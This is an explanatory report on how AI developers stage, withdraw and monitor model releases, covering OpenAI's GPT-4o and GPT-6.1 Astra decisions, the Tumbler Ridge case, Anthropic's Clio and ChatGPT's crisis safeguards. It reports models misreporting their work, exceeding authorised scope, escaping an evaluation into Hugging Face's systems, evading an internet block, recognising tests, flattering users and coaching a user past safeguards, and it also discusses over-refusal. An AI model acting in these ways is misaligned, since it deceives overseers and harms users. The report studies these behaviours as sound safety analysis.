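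In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give detailed feedback.

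OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It promised to announce even small changes from then on and to list their known limitations. Besides making the company more open, this should help it detect problems, since users who know that the model has changed can report a problem as a fault in the new version.

### Limits on Bing Chat and Apple's news summaries

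A company can also restrict the part of a product that fails and leave the rest running. Microsoft did this with Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened it to people on a waiting list. Within days, users were publishing long exchanges in which the chatbot became hostile or declared its feelings. In the best-known case, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

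Microsoft wrote on its blog that chats of 15 or more questions could lead the model to respond in a tone it hadn't intended. The company hadn't fully foreseen that people would talk to a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February, it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and by June it allowed 30 exchanges per conversation.

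The limit was quick to apply and suited a fault that grew with the length of the chat, but it was crude because it interrupted people doing long, harmless tasks just as often as people provoking the chatbot. Microsoft then raised the limit in small steps, which worked as a second staged release because the company could watch for trouble at each length before allowing the next. Long conversations later proved dangerous for some suicidal users of ChatGPT as well.

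Apple's iPhone software used a language model to condense several notifications into one line. In December 2024, the BBC complained about a summary of its news alerts that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Other false headlines followed.

Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025. It released the change to the general public on 27 January, more than six weeks after the BBC's complaint. OpenAI finished rolling back its update about five days after it began releasing it. OpenAI was faster partly because it could change ChatGPT on its own servers, while Apple sent out the suspension in a software update that people had to install.

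News summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to have them, and the setup screen warns that summarising may change the meaning of a headline. People who don't want the feature can leave it off, but the warning doesn't make the summaries more accurate for those who turn it on. Readers who have to open every article to check its summary gain little from the feature. Publishers have no say in whether users turn it on, even though their names still appear beside false headlines.

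### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task that the user had authorised, without checking first. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

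In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. The model after GPT-6 Astra again had trouble staying within its authorised scope, so Astra's perfect score on this related test was a poor guide to how the next model would behave.

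The fault came with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A model that works harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past limits the user intended. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance is hard to find.

An A/B test might well have favoured this model too. People like an assistant that finishes the job, and a user who receives a false but plausible report has no reason to press thumbs-down. Internal testers can catch a false report more easily because they can compare it with a log of the model's actions.

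Press coverage sometimes confused this decision with another. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a research model in training got around a block on internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the two decisions involved different models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

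GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, still had some form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as intended. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. It evidently considered the remaining problem small enough to go ahead with the release, which suggests that it had stopped GPT-6.1 because of several faults together.

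GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens the first stage of any staged release, because a model that behaves better under test can pass and then act differently with customers. Later stages therefore matter more, even though they expose real users to the model.

The new models also had drawbacks for some users beyond the delay. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests and acknowledges that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

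A version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat followed about a week later. OpenAI released it first to Plus and Pro subscribers and business customers, with no date for free users. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* points out that GPT-6 had gone to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October. In tests on difficult requests, the new version refused legitimate ones slightly more often. Releasing a model to subscribers first exposes fewer people to a fault, but it is also a way to sell subscriptions. Subscribers may use ChatGPT differently from everyone else, so a week without reported problems among them is weaker evidence of safety than the same result in a random sample of users.

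### The cost of waiting and the cost of withdrawing

A company with doubts about a new version can launch it or wait. Launching a faulty version does damage, and delaying a good one deprives users of an improvement. Let *p* be the chance that the version is faulty, *h* the harm per day of a faulty version, *t* the number of days until rollback is complete, *b* the benefit per day of a good version and *d* the number of days the launch is delayed.

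*expected cost of launching = p × h × t*

*expected cost of waiting = (1 − p) × b × d*

The GPT-4o update was in general use for about four days. Suppose that the testers' unease implied a 30% chance of a real fault, and that investigating it would have taken a week. If *h* is the harm done by a day of the faulty version and *b* is the benefit of a day of the good version, the expected harm from launching is 0.3 × *h* × 4 = 1.2*h*, and the expected benefit lost by waiting is 0.7 × *b* × 7 = 4.9*b*. Waiting is better if *h* is more than about four times *b*, which seems likely for a small change of personality in a product that people consult about their health and relationships.

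Releasing the update to 1% of users first would limit the fault to that group, but only if OpenAI could detect it there. In April 2025 it couldn't, because it counted the fault as a success in the trial.

Rollback also has drawbacks, because people get used to a model's manner and some build their work around it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days.

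The formula also assumes that the harm stops once the developer restores the old version. This is roughly true of an annoying tone, but much less so of advice someone has already followed. It is least true of a model that acts on its own, because restoring the old version doesn't unsend an email or recover a deleted file. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to work for long periods with little supervision, so the case for waiting was much stronger than it had been for GPT-4o.

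The delay was fairly short. GPT-6.1 Astra might have appeared on any day in October, so its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 17 to 47 days later. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and lost only the difference between the two versions. The commercial risk to OpenAI was greater. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to launch too early, because it bears much of the loss from waiting while users bear much of the harm from a faulty launch.

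## Account monitoring and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies keep monitoring accounts after a release because rolling back a faulty model doesn't help when the danger comes from a particular user. Account monitoring can draw on weeks of conversations and lead to a ban or a report to the police, whereas a live filter can only stop the current exchange, and each message must be classified within seconds.

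### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI described its process in April 2026:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
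4. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

OpenAI handled suicidal users differently. According to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*, its policy in August 2025 was to direct them to crisis services and to protect their privacy by not reporting them to the police.

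Some abuse is visible only when staff compare accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so even a perfect filter that checked each conversation separately would have passed them all. Anthropic found the network by noticing how similar the requests were, and banned it.

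A company can still see only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers usually combine chatbots with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

### Two accounts and one ban

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

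OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Staff then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, and they banned the account without reporting it (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI told CityNews that its threshold for a report was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). O'Leary wrote that, based on what the company could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Unlike a ban, which required only a violation of the usage rules, a report required predicting what the user would do next.

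The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the case and that some had urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities. The families and other plaintiffs now suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

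The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the police information about both accounts. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged users with deactivated accounts to open new ones. A ban can make monitoring harder, because if the company doesn't recognise a returning user, it can't connect the new account to the old one's history.

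The model's own safeguards may have failed too. In September 2026, the US magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that the chatbot had told her how to bypass its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article didn't describe its sources. If the magazine's account is accurate, better refusal training might have prevented some of the exchanges that reviewers later had to judge.

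### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for police reports before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in her letter that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped revise them "several months" earlier. Under the new criteria, a user can be considered an imminent risk without having told ChatGPT their target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account under these criteria.

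That is easier to conclude after an attack than before one. A fairer test would have reviewers judge a mix of old cases without knowing the outcomes, then count how many harmless and how many dangerous users they reported.

After the shooting, OpenAI also promised to:

- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- improve its detection of banned users who return
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated tools flag possible violence

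Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced further changes to ChatGPT. The chatbot would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and could end a conversation in which someone kept returning to the idea of seriously hurting others. If this happened repeatedly, OpenAI could temporarily suspend the account, which gives it an option short of a permanent ban.

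OpenAI now reports far more people to law enforcement. It used to report roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. From July to September 2026 it made over 200 reports, according to the company's own count, cited in Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that pace, OpenAI would make more than 800 reports a year, at least about 27 times as many as before. The two figures come from different sources, so they may not count the same things.

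Even 200 reports in a quarter is only about one for every six million of the product's roughly 1.2 billion users. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries' police received the reports or how many led to arrests. OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those details.

### Should OpenAI report more people?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff met to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for notifying the police. According to Mint, investigators wanted to notify the police much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. One case involved a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, and OpenAI had reported it. Another involved a Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his school in detail and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders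 decided not to report him. Employees don't know of any violence by him since, though he may still have been dangerous at the time.

One argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to police is that a missed attacker may kill several people, while a mistaken report usually leads to an unpleasant police visit. Police can also check what a chatbot company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had posted elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters.

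A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, *e* the chance that a police visit prevents the attack, *h* the harm of the attack and *c* the harm of visiting someone harmless. A report does more good than harm if:

*p × e × h > (1 − p) × c*

If a visit prevents one attack in five and an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken visit, a report is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.5% (1 / 201). At that threshold, the police would visit 200 harmless people for every real attacker. "Imminent and credible" suggests a much higher probability.

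These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out people who were never reported. If users expect ChatGPT to pass their words to the police, someone with frightening thoughts about hurting others may stop mentioning them, and then the chatbot can't direct that person to help. If each report, right or wrong, does 20 times as much harm in this way as one mistaken visit, the threshold rises to about 10% (21 / 201). Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many people would stop seeking help, which OpenAI's count of reports doesn't measure.

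Reviewers also can't estimate *p* precisely from a conversation. Novelists, players of violent games and people with intrusive thoughts may write much the same things as someone planning an attack. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoided "over-enforcement" partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Mint reported that the company was particularly concerned about young people and their families.

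The results of reporting a user to law enforcement can vary widely. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes one case in which a 25-year-old wrote to ChatGPT about abducting and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted police in Florida. A court later gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning guns.

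The other case, in Brazil, is disputed. Police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which might show that he was playing a role or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

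Users' privacy is also at risk when OpenAI doesn't report anyone, because police can ask for the records it keeps. The table covers requests from authorities, using figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and *Trust & transparency*. It excludes reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 224 | 620 |
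| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. The totals don't show how many requests concerned violence.

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Families of the victims filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026. Witnesses announced 30 more around the start of September, after mediation failed. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accusing OpenAI of walking away from the talks. The province then sued as well, in part to make OpenAI pay for a new secondary school and mental health services.

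By 19 November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting in a federal court in California, and it asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

Psychotherapists in California have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is strongest for users who confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding whether to warn anyone, while OpenAI's reviewers work from a written record.

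A legal duty to warn would probably lead companies to report more people. If a company has to pay damages for a missed attack but nothing for a mistaken report, its safest choice is to report doubtful cases and leave the police to assess them. A court or legislature that imposed such a duty would also need to limit careless reports.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on stored communications as arguments against the release. The judge found none of these sufficient and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

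The release should let outsiders judge whether the June 2025 conversations met OpenAI's threshold. It also shows other users that a court can make their conversations public, although the public interest in disclosure would rarely be this strong.

Canada's federal government has also put pressure on OpenAI, saying that the Mother Jones report raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). In a separate case, Florida investigators opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

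### Finding patterns without reading every chat

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, is an attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the similar ones.
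3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

An analyst sees a description of a group, such as people asking for help debugging code, but not who asked. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

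Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations it had generated on known topics. Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no final group contained private information. Anthropic's definition of private information included details that would identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

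Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

The privacy results also don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse. In these investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. Anthropic has to identify accounts in order to ban them, but this means that users' privacy depends more on the company's internal rules than on Clio's design.

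Anthropic used this version to find the keyword network, as well as a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role play and accounts that were reselling access to Claude. People reviewed suspicious groups before the company acted, because a group can include innocent users. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected misuse before the 2024 US election and after it let Claude operate a computer.

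Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers. They had wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues looked for these errors by treating a second model's harm scores for the conversations as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that the model and the classifiers shared.

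Clio is poorly suited to a case like Tumbler Ridge. Its standard version discards small groups, and even without that limit it identifies patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic has since added the account-level summaries and the default 30-day retention for Mythos-class models described earlier. These measures make a lone dangerous user easier to find, but they require the company to keep and examine more of what other users write.

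## ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI did not report suicidal users to the police, so their safety depended mainly on how ChatGPT responded to them. On 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

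Thubron writes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam started using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. No court had tested these allegations when OpenAI responded in November 2025. The company denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also accused the parents of quoting his chats selectively, but the logs it cited remain under seal, so outsiders can't check the missing context.

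On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), without mentioning Adam, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail. One likely reason is that the model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is the user's view of their situation and the model's sympathetic replies, which may influence the next answer more than the safety training does.

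OpenAI also acknowledged that its filters had let through some answers they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

### From detecting a crisis to telling a friend

Many users in crisis never say outright that they are in danger, so ChatGPT has to detect less direct signs. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they can drive around the clock. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have treated this as play and encouraged it by asking curious questions. To improve detection, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment, with descriptions of good and bad replies to each.

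Some warning signs appear only across several chats, as when a user mentions suicide one day and asks an ordinary-looking question on another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a separate model records earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations by the company, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question in a later chat as a sign of danger.

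**Supportive replies.** Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and direct the user to help. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. An update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 extended this training to delusions and emotional reliance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or friend.

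**Switching models.** OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued, announced that a router would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently. Unlike Anthropic's fallback for Fable, the router chooses a model that OpenAI considers better suited to the conversation.

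In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders that encourage ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions. The reminders address the safeguards' weakness in long conversations only if the user stops, and someone in a crisis at night may not want to.

**A trusted contact.** On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to release a feature that can alert another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

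1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. Trained staff review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It includes no quotations from the chat.

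The human review reduces false alarms, and the short message protects the user's privacy. But the feature helps only people who set it up before a crisis and have someone to name. A user who fears the alert may also remove the contact or stop talking openly, just as someone with violent thoughts might stay silent for fear of a police visit. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts already received similar alerts.

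| Safeguard | When it began | Latest public description |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive replies and helplines | Early 2023 | In use, May 2026 |
| Break reminders | August 2025 | In use, May 2026 |
| Switching models | Tests in September 2025 | In use, October 2025 |
| Trusted contact | May 2026 | Optional, for adults |
| Notes across chats | Announced in May 2026 | In use, May 2026 |

OpenAI's May 2026 list of safeguards for distressed users doesn't mention switching, so it is unclear whether the router still does this. The list also doesn't include a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT, which the company considered building in August 2025.

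### How many users, and how much better?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people these safeguards concern and how well the updated model served them, and it published the main results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The automated scores are the share of replies that met the company's standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

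| Measure | Psychosis, mania and related problems | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Automated score, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated drop in undesired replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

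The 0.07% figure covers possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania, and the suicide figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share hadn't changed since October, 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

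These estimates are sensitive to small errors. For example, if 0.10% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.07% of everyone else, OpenAI would report 0.08% + 0.07% = 0.15%, which is 50% more than the true share. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped train and evaluate the chatbot by writing example replies, analysing its answers, rating their safety or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from old and new models. Their expertise makes the ratings more credible, but OpenAI recruited them and chose the conversations.

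The clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. On mental health conversations, the automated share of undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. For emotional reliance, the automated drop was 94% and the clinicians' was 42%. The automated scores compared the new model with the first GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI had already described the first GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so all else being equal, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement.

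OpenAI's test design probably explains part of this gap. According to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled poorly, as it also did for its later refusal tests. This choice favours the newer model. The two largest gains also came from tests created for this update. On OpenAI's older test of replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves, the score rose only from 87.4% to 93.3%.

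Clinicians judging the same answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each labelled half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 97% therefore means that a grading model found 97% of the replies consistent with OpenAI's guide, not that any given psychiatrist would be satisfied with 97% of them.

### Did the long conversations get safer?

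OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. The risk to a user depends on whether that figure counts replies or whole conversations. If each reply in a dangerous exchange had an independent 95% chance of being safe, a 20-reply exchange would be safe throughout only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Users would be much safer if 95% of whole conversations stayed safe.

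In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the company must have used a harder test or measured something else. The gain is also hard to judge without the starting score. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first would still leave 70% of responses unsafe.

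When the danger was spread over several chats, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the safety notes, which suggests that the notes don't make ordinary replies much worse for most people.

### What outside researchers found

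Many independent tests send a chatbot one question at a time. In a study by McBain and colleagues, which the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* considers the most methodologically robust, researchers used 30 questions about suicide that experts had sorted by risk. They asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, always answered the very-low-risk questions and always declined the very-high-risk ones. Across the studies in the review, chatbots did reasonably well at these extremes but failed on questions of intermediate risk, which might come from a worried relative or from someone in danger.

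*Beyond Simulations* (2026) also used 30 questions sorted by clinicians, this time to test three GPT-5 models. It separately measured how often the models gave harmful answers to prompts about self-harm.

| Model | High-risk questions answered directly | Very-high-risk questions answered directly | Harmful answers to self-harm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 0.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 13.7% | 44% |
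| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 0.2% | 29% |

Direct answers aren't always bad, and a single question accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.1's score in the very-high-risk group. The harmful answers are harder to excuse. On this test, both later models did worse than GPT-5, so OpenAI's gains in October 2025 did not necessarily carry over to later versions. Ash, an app designed for mental health support, gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the self-harm prompts. It also declined more questions than the general chatbots, which a specialised app can do more easily.

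The evidence on delusions agrees better with OpenAI's account. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often chatbots show behaviours linked to delusional thinking.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Claiming a unique connection with the user | 3.9% | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| Facilitating self-harm | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Affirming the user | 64.3% | 88.6% | 61.7% |

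OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on every measure in the table. GPT-5.4 affirmed users almost as often as GPT-4 Turbo but rarely endorsed a delusion, so a model can apparently be warm without agreeing to everything.

Other researchers have built tests that resemble real use more closely. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used real cases of harm to write scenarios that worsen in stages, then ran each as a full conversation with several models, producing 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles of users with different symptoms and degrees of suicidal thinking. Three language models each played all ten users in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for a total of 90 conversations.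 Clinicians and language models then rated the chatbots on the same form, so researchers can check whether automated ratings can replace expert ones. Testing with simulated users puts no real users at risk, but a language model playing a user may describe despair more clearly than a frightened person would.

These results cannot directly confirm or refute OpenAI's percentages, because the prompts and standards differ. Together they suggest that responses to delusions have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but progress in responses to questions about suicide is much less certain. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, so the results do not cover GPT-6, which ChatGPT users have had since October 2026.

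### Refusing to talk or staying in the conversation

A company could avoid many dangerous answers by having the chatbot recite a hotline number and stop. But this may feel like another rejection to someone who has told nobody else, and it may waste a chance to help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbots' answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. The review suggests that developers may have made their models too cautious. In another study, chatbots usually gave emergency resources but often got their details wrong.

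Keeping the user in conversation is also risky, because the safeguards are weakest in long exchanges and a sympathetic, always-available chatbot can prolong those exchanges. Microsoft solved a similar problem in Bing Chat by limiting the number of messages, but a fixed limit could cut off a suicidal user in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to keep talking while directing the user towards other people. OpenAI's sample replies show how hard this is. The reply to the user who feared the aircraft recommends a professional or a friend, then adds "Let's keep talking" and ends with a question. The reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over people encourages human contact, but also ends by asking the user to say more.

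OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT, although it says it doesn't measure success by time spent. The Decoder cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. The October 2025 evaluation scored ChatGPT's replies but didn't measure whether distressed users contacted someone else after the chat, which would be a useful measure of success.

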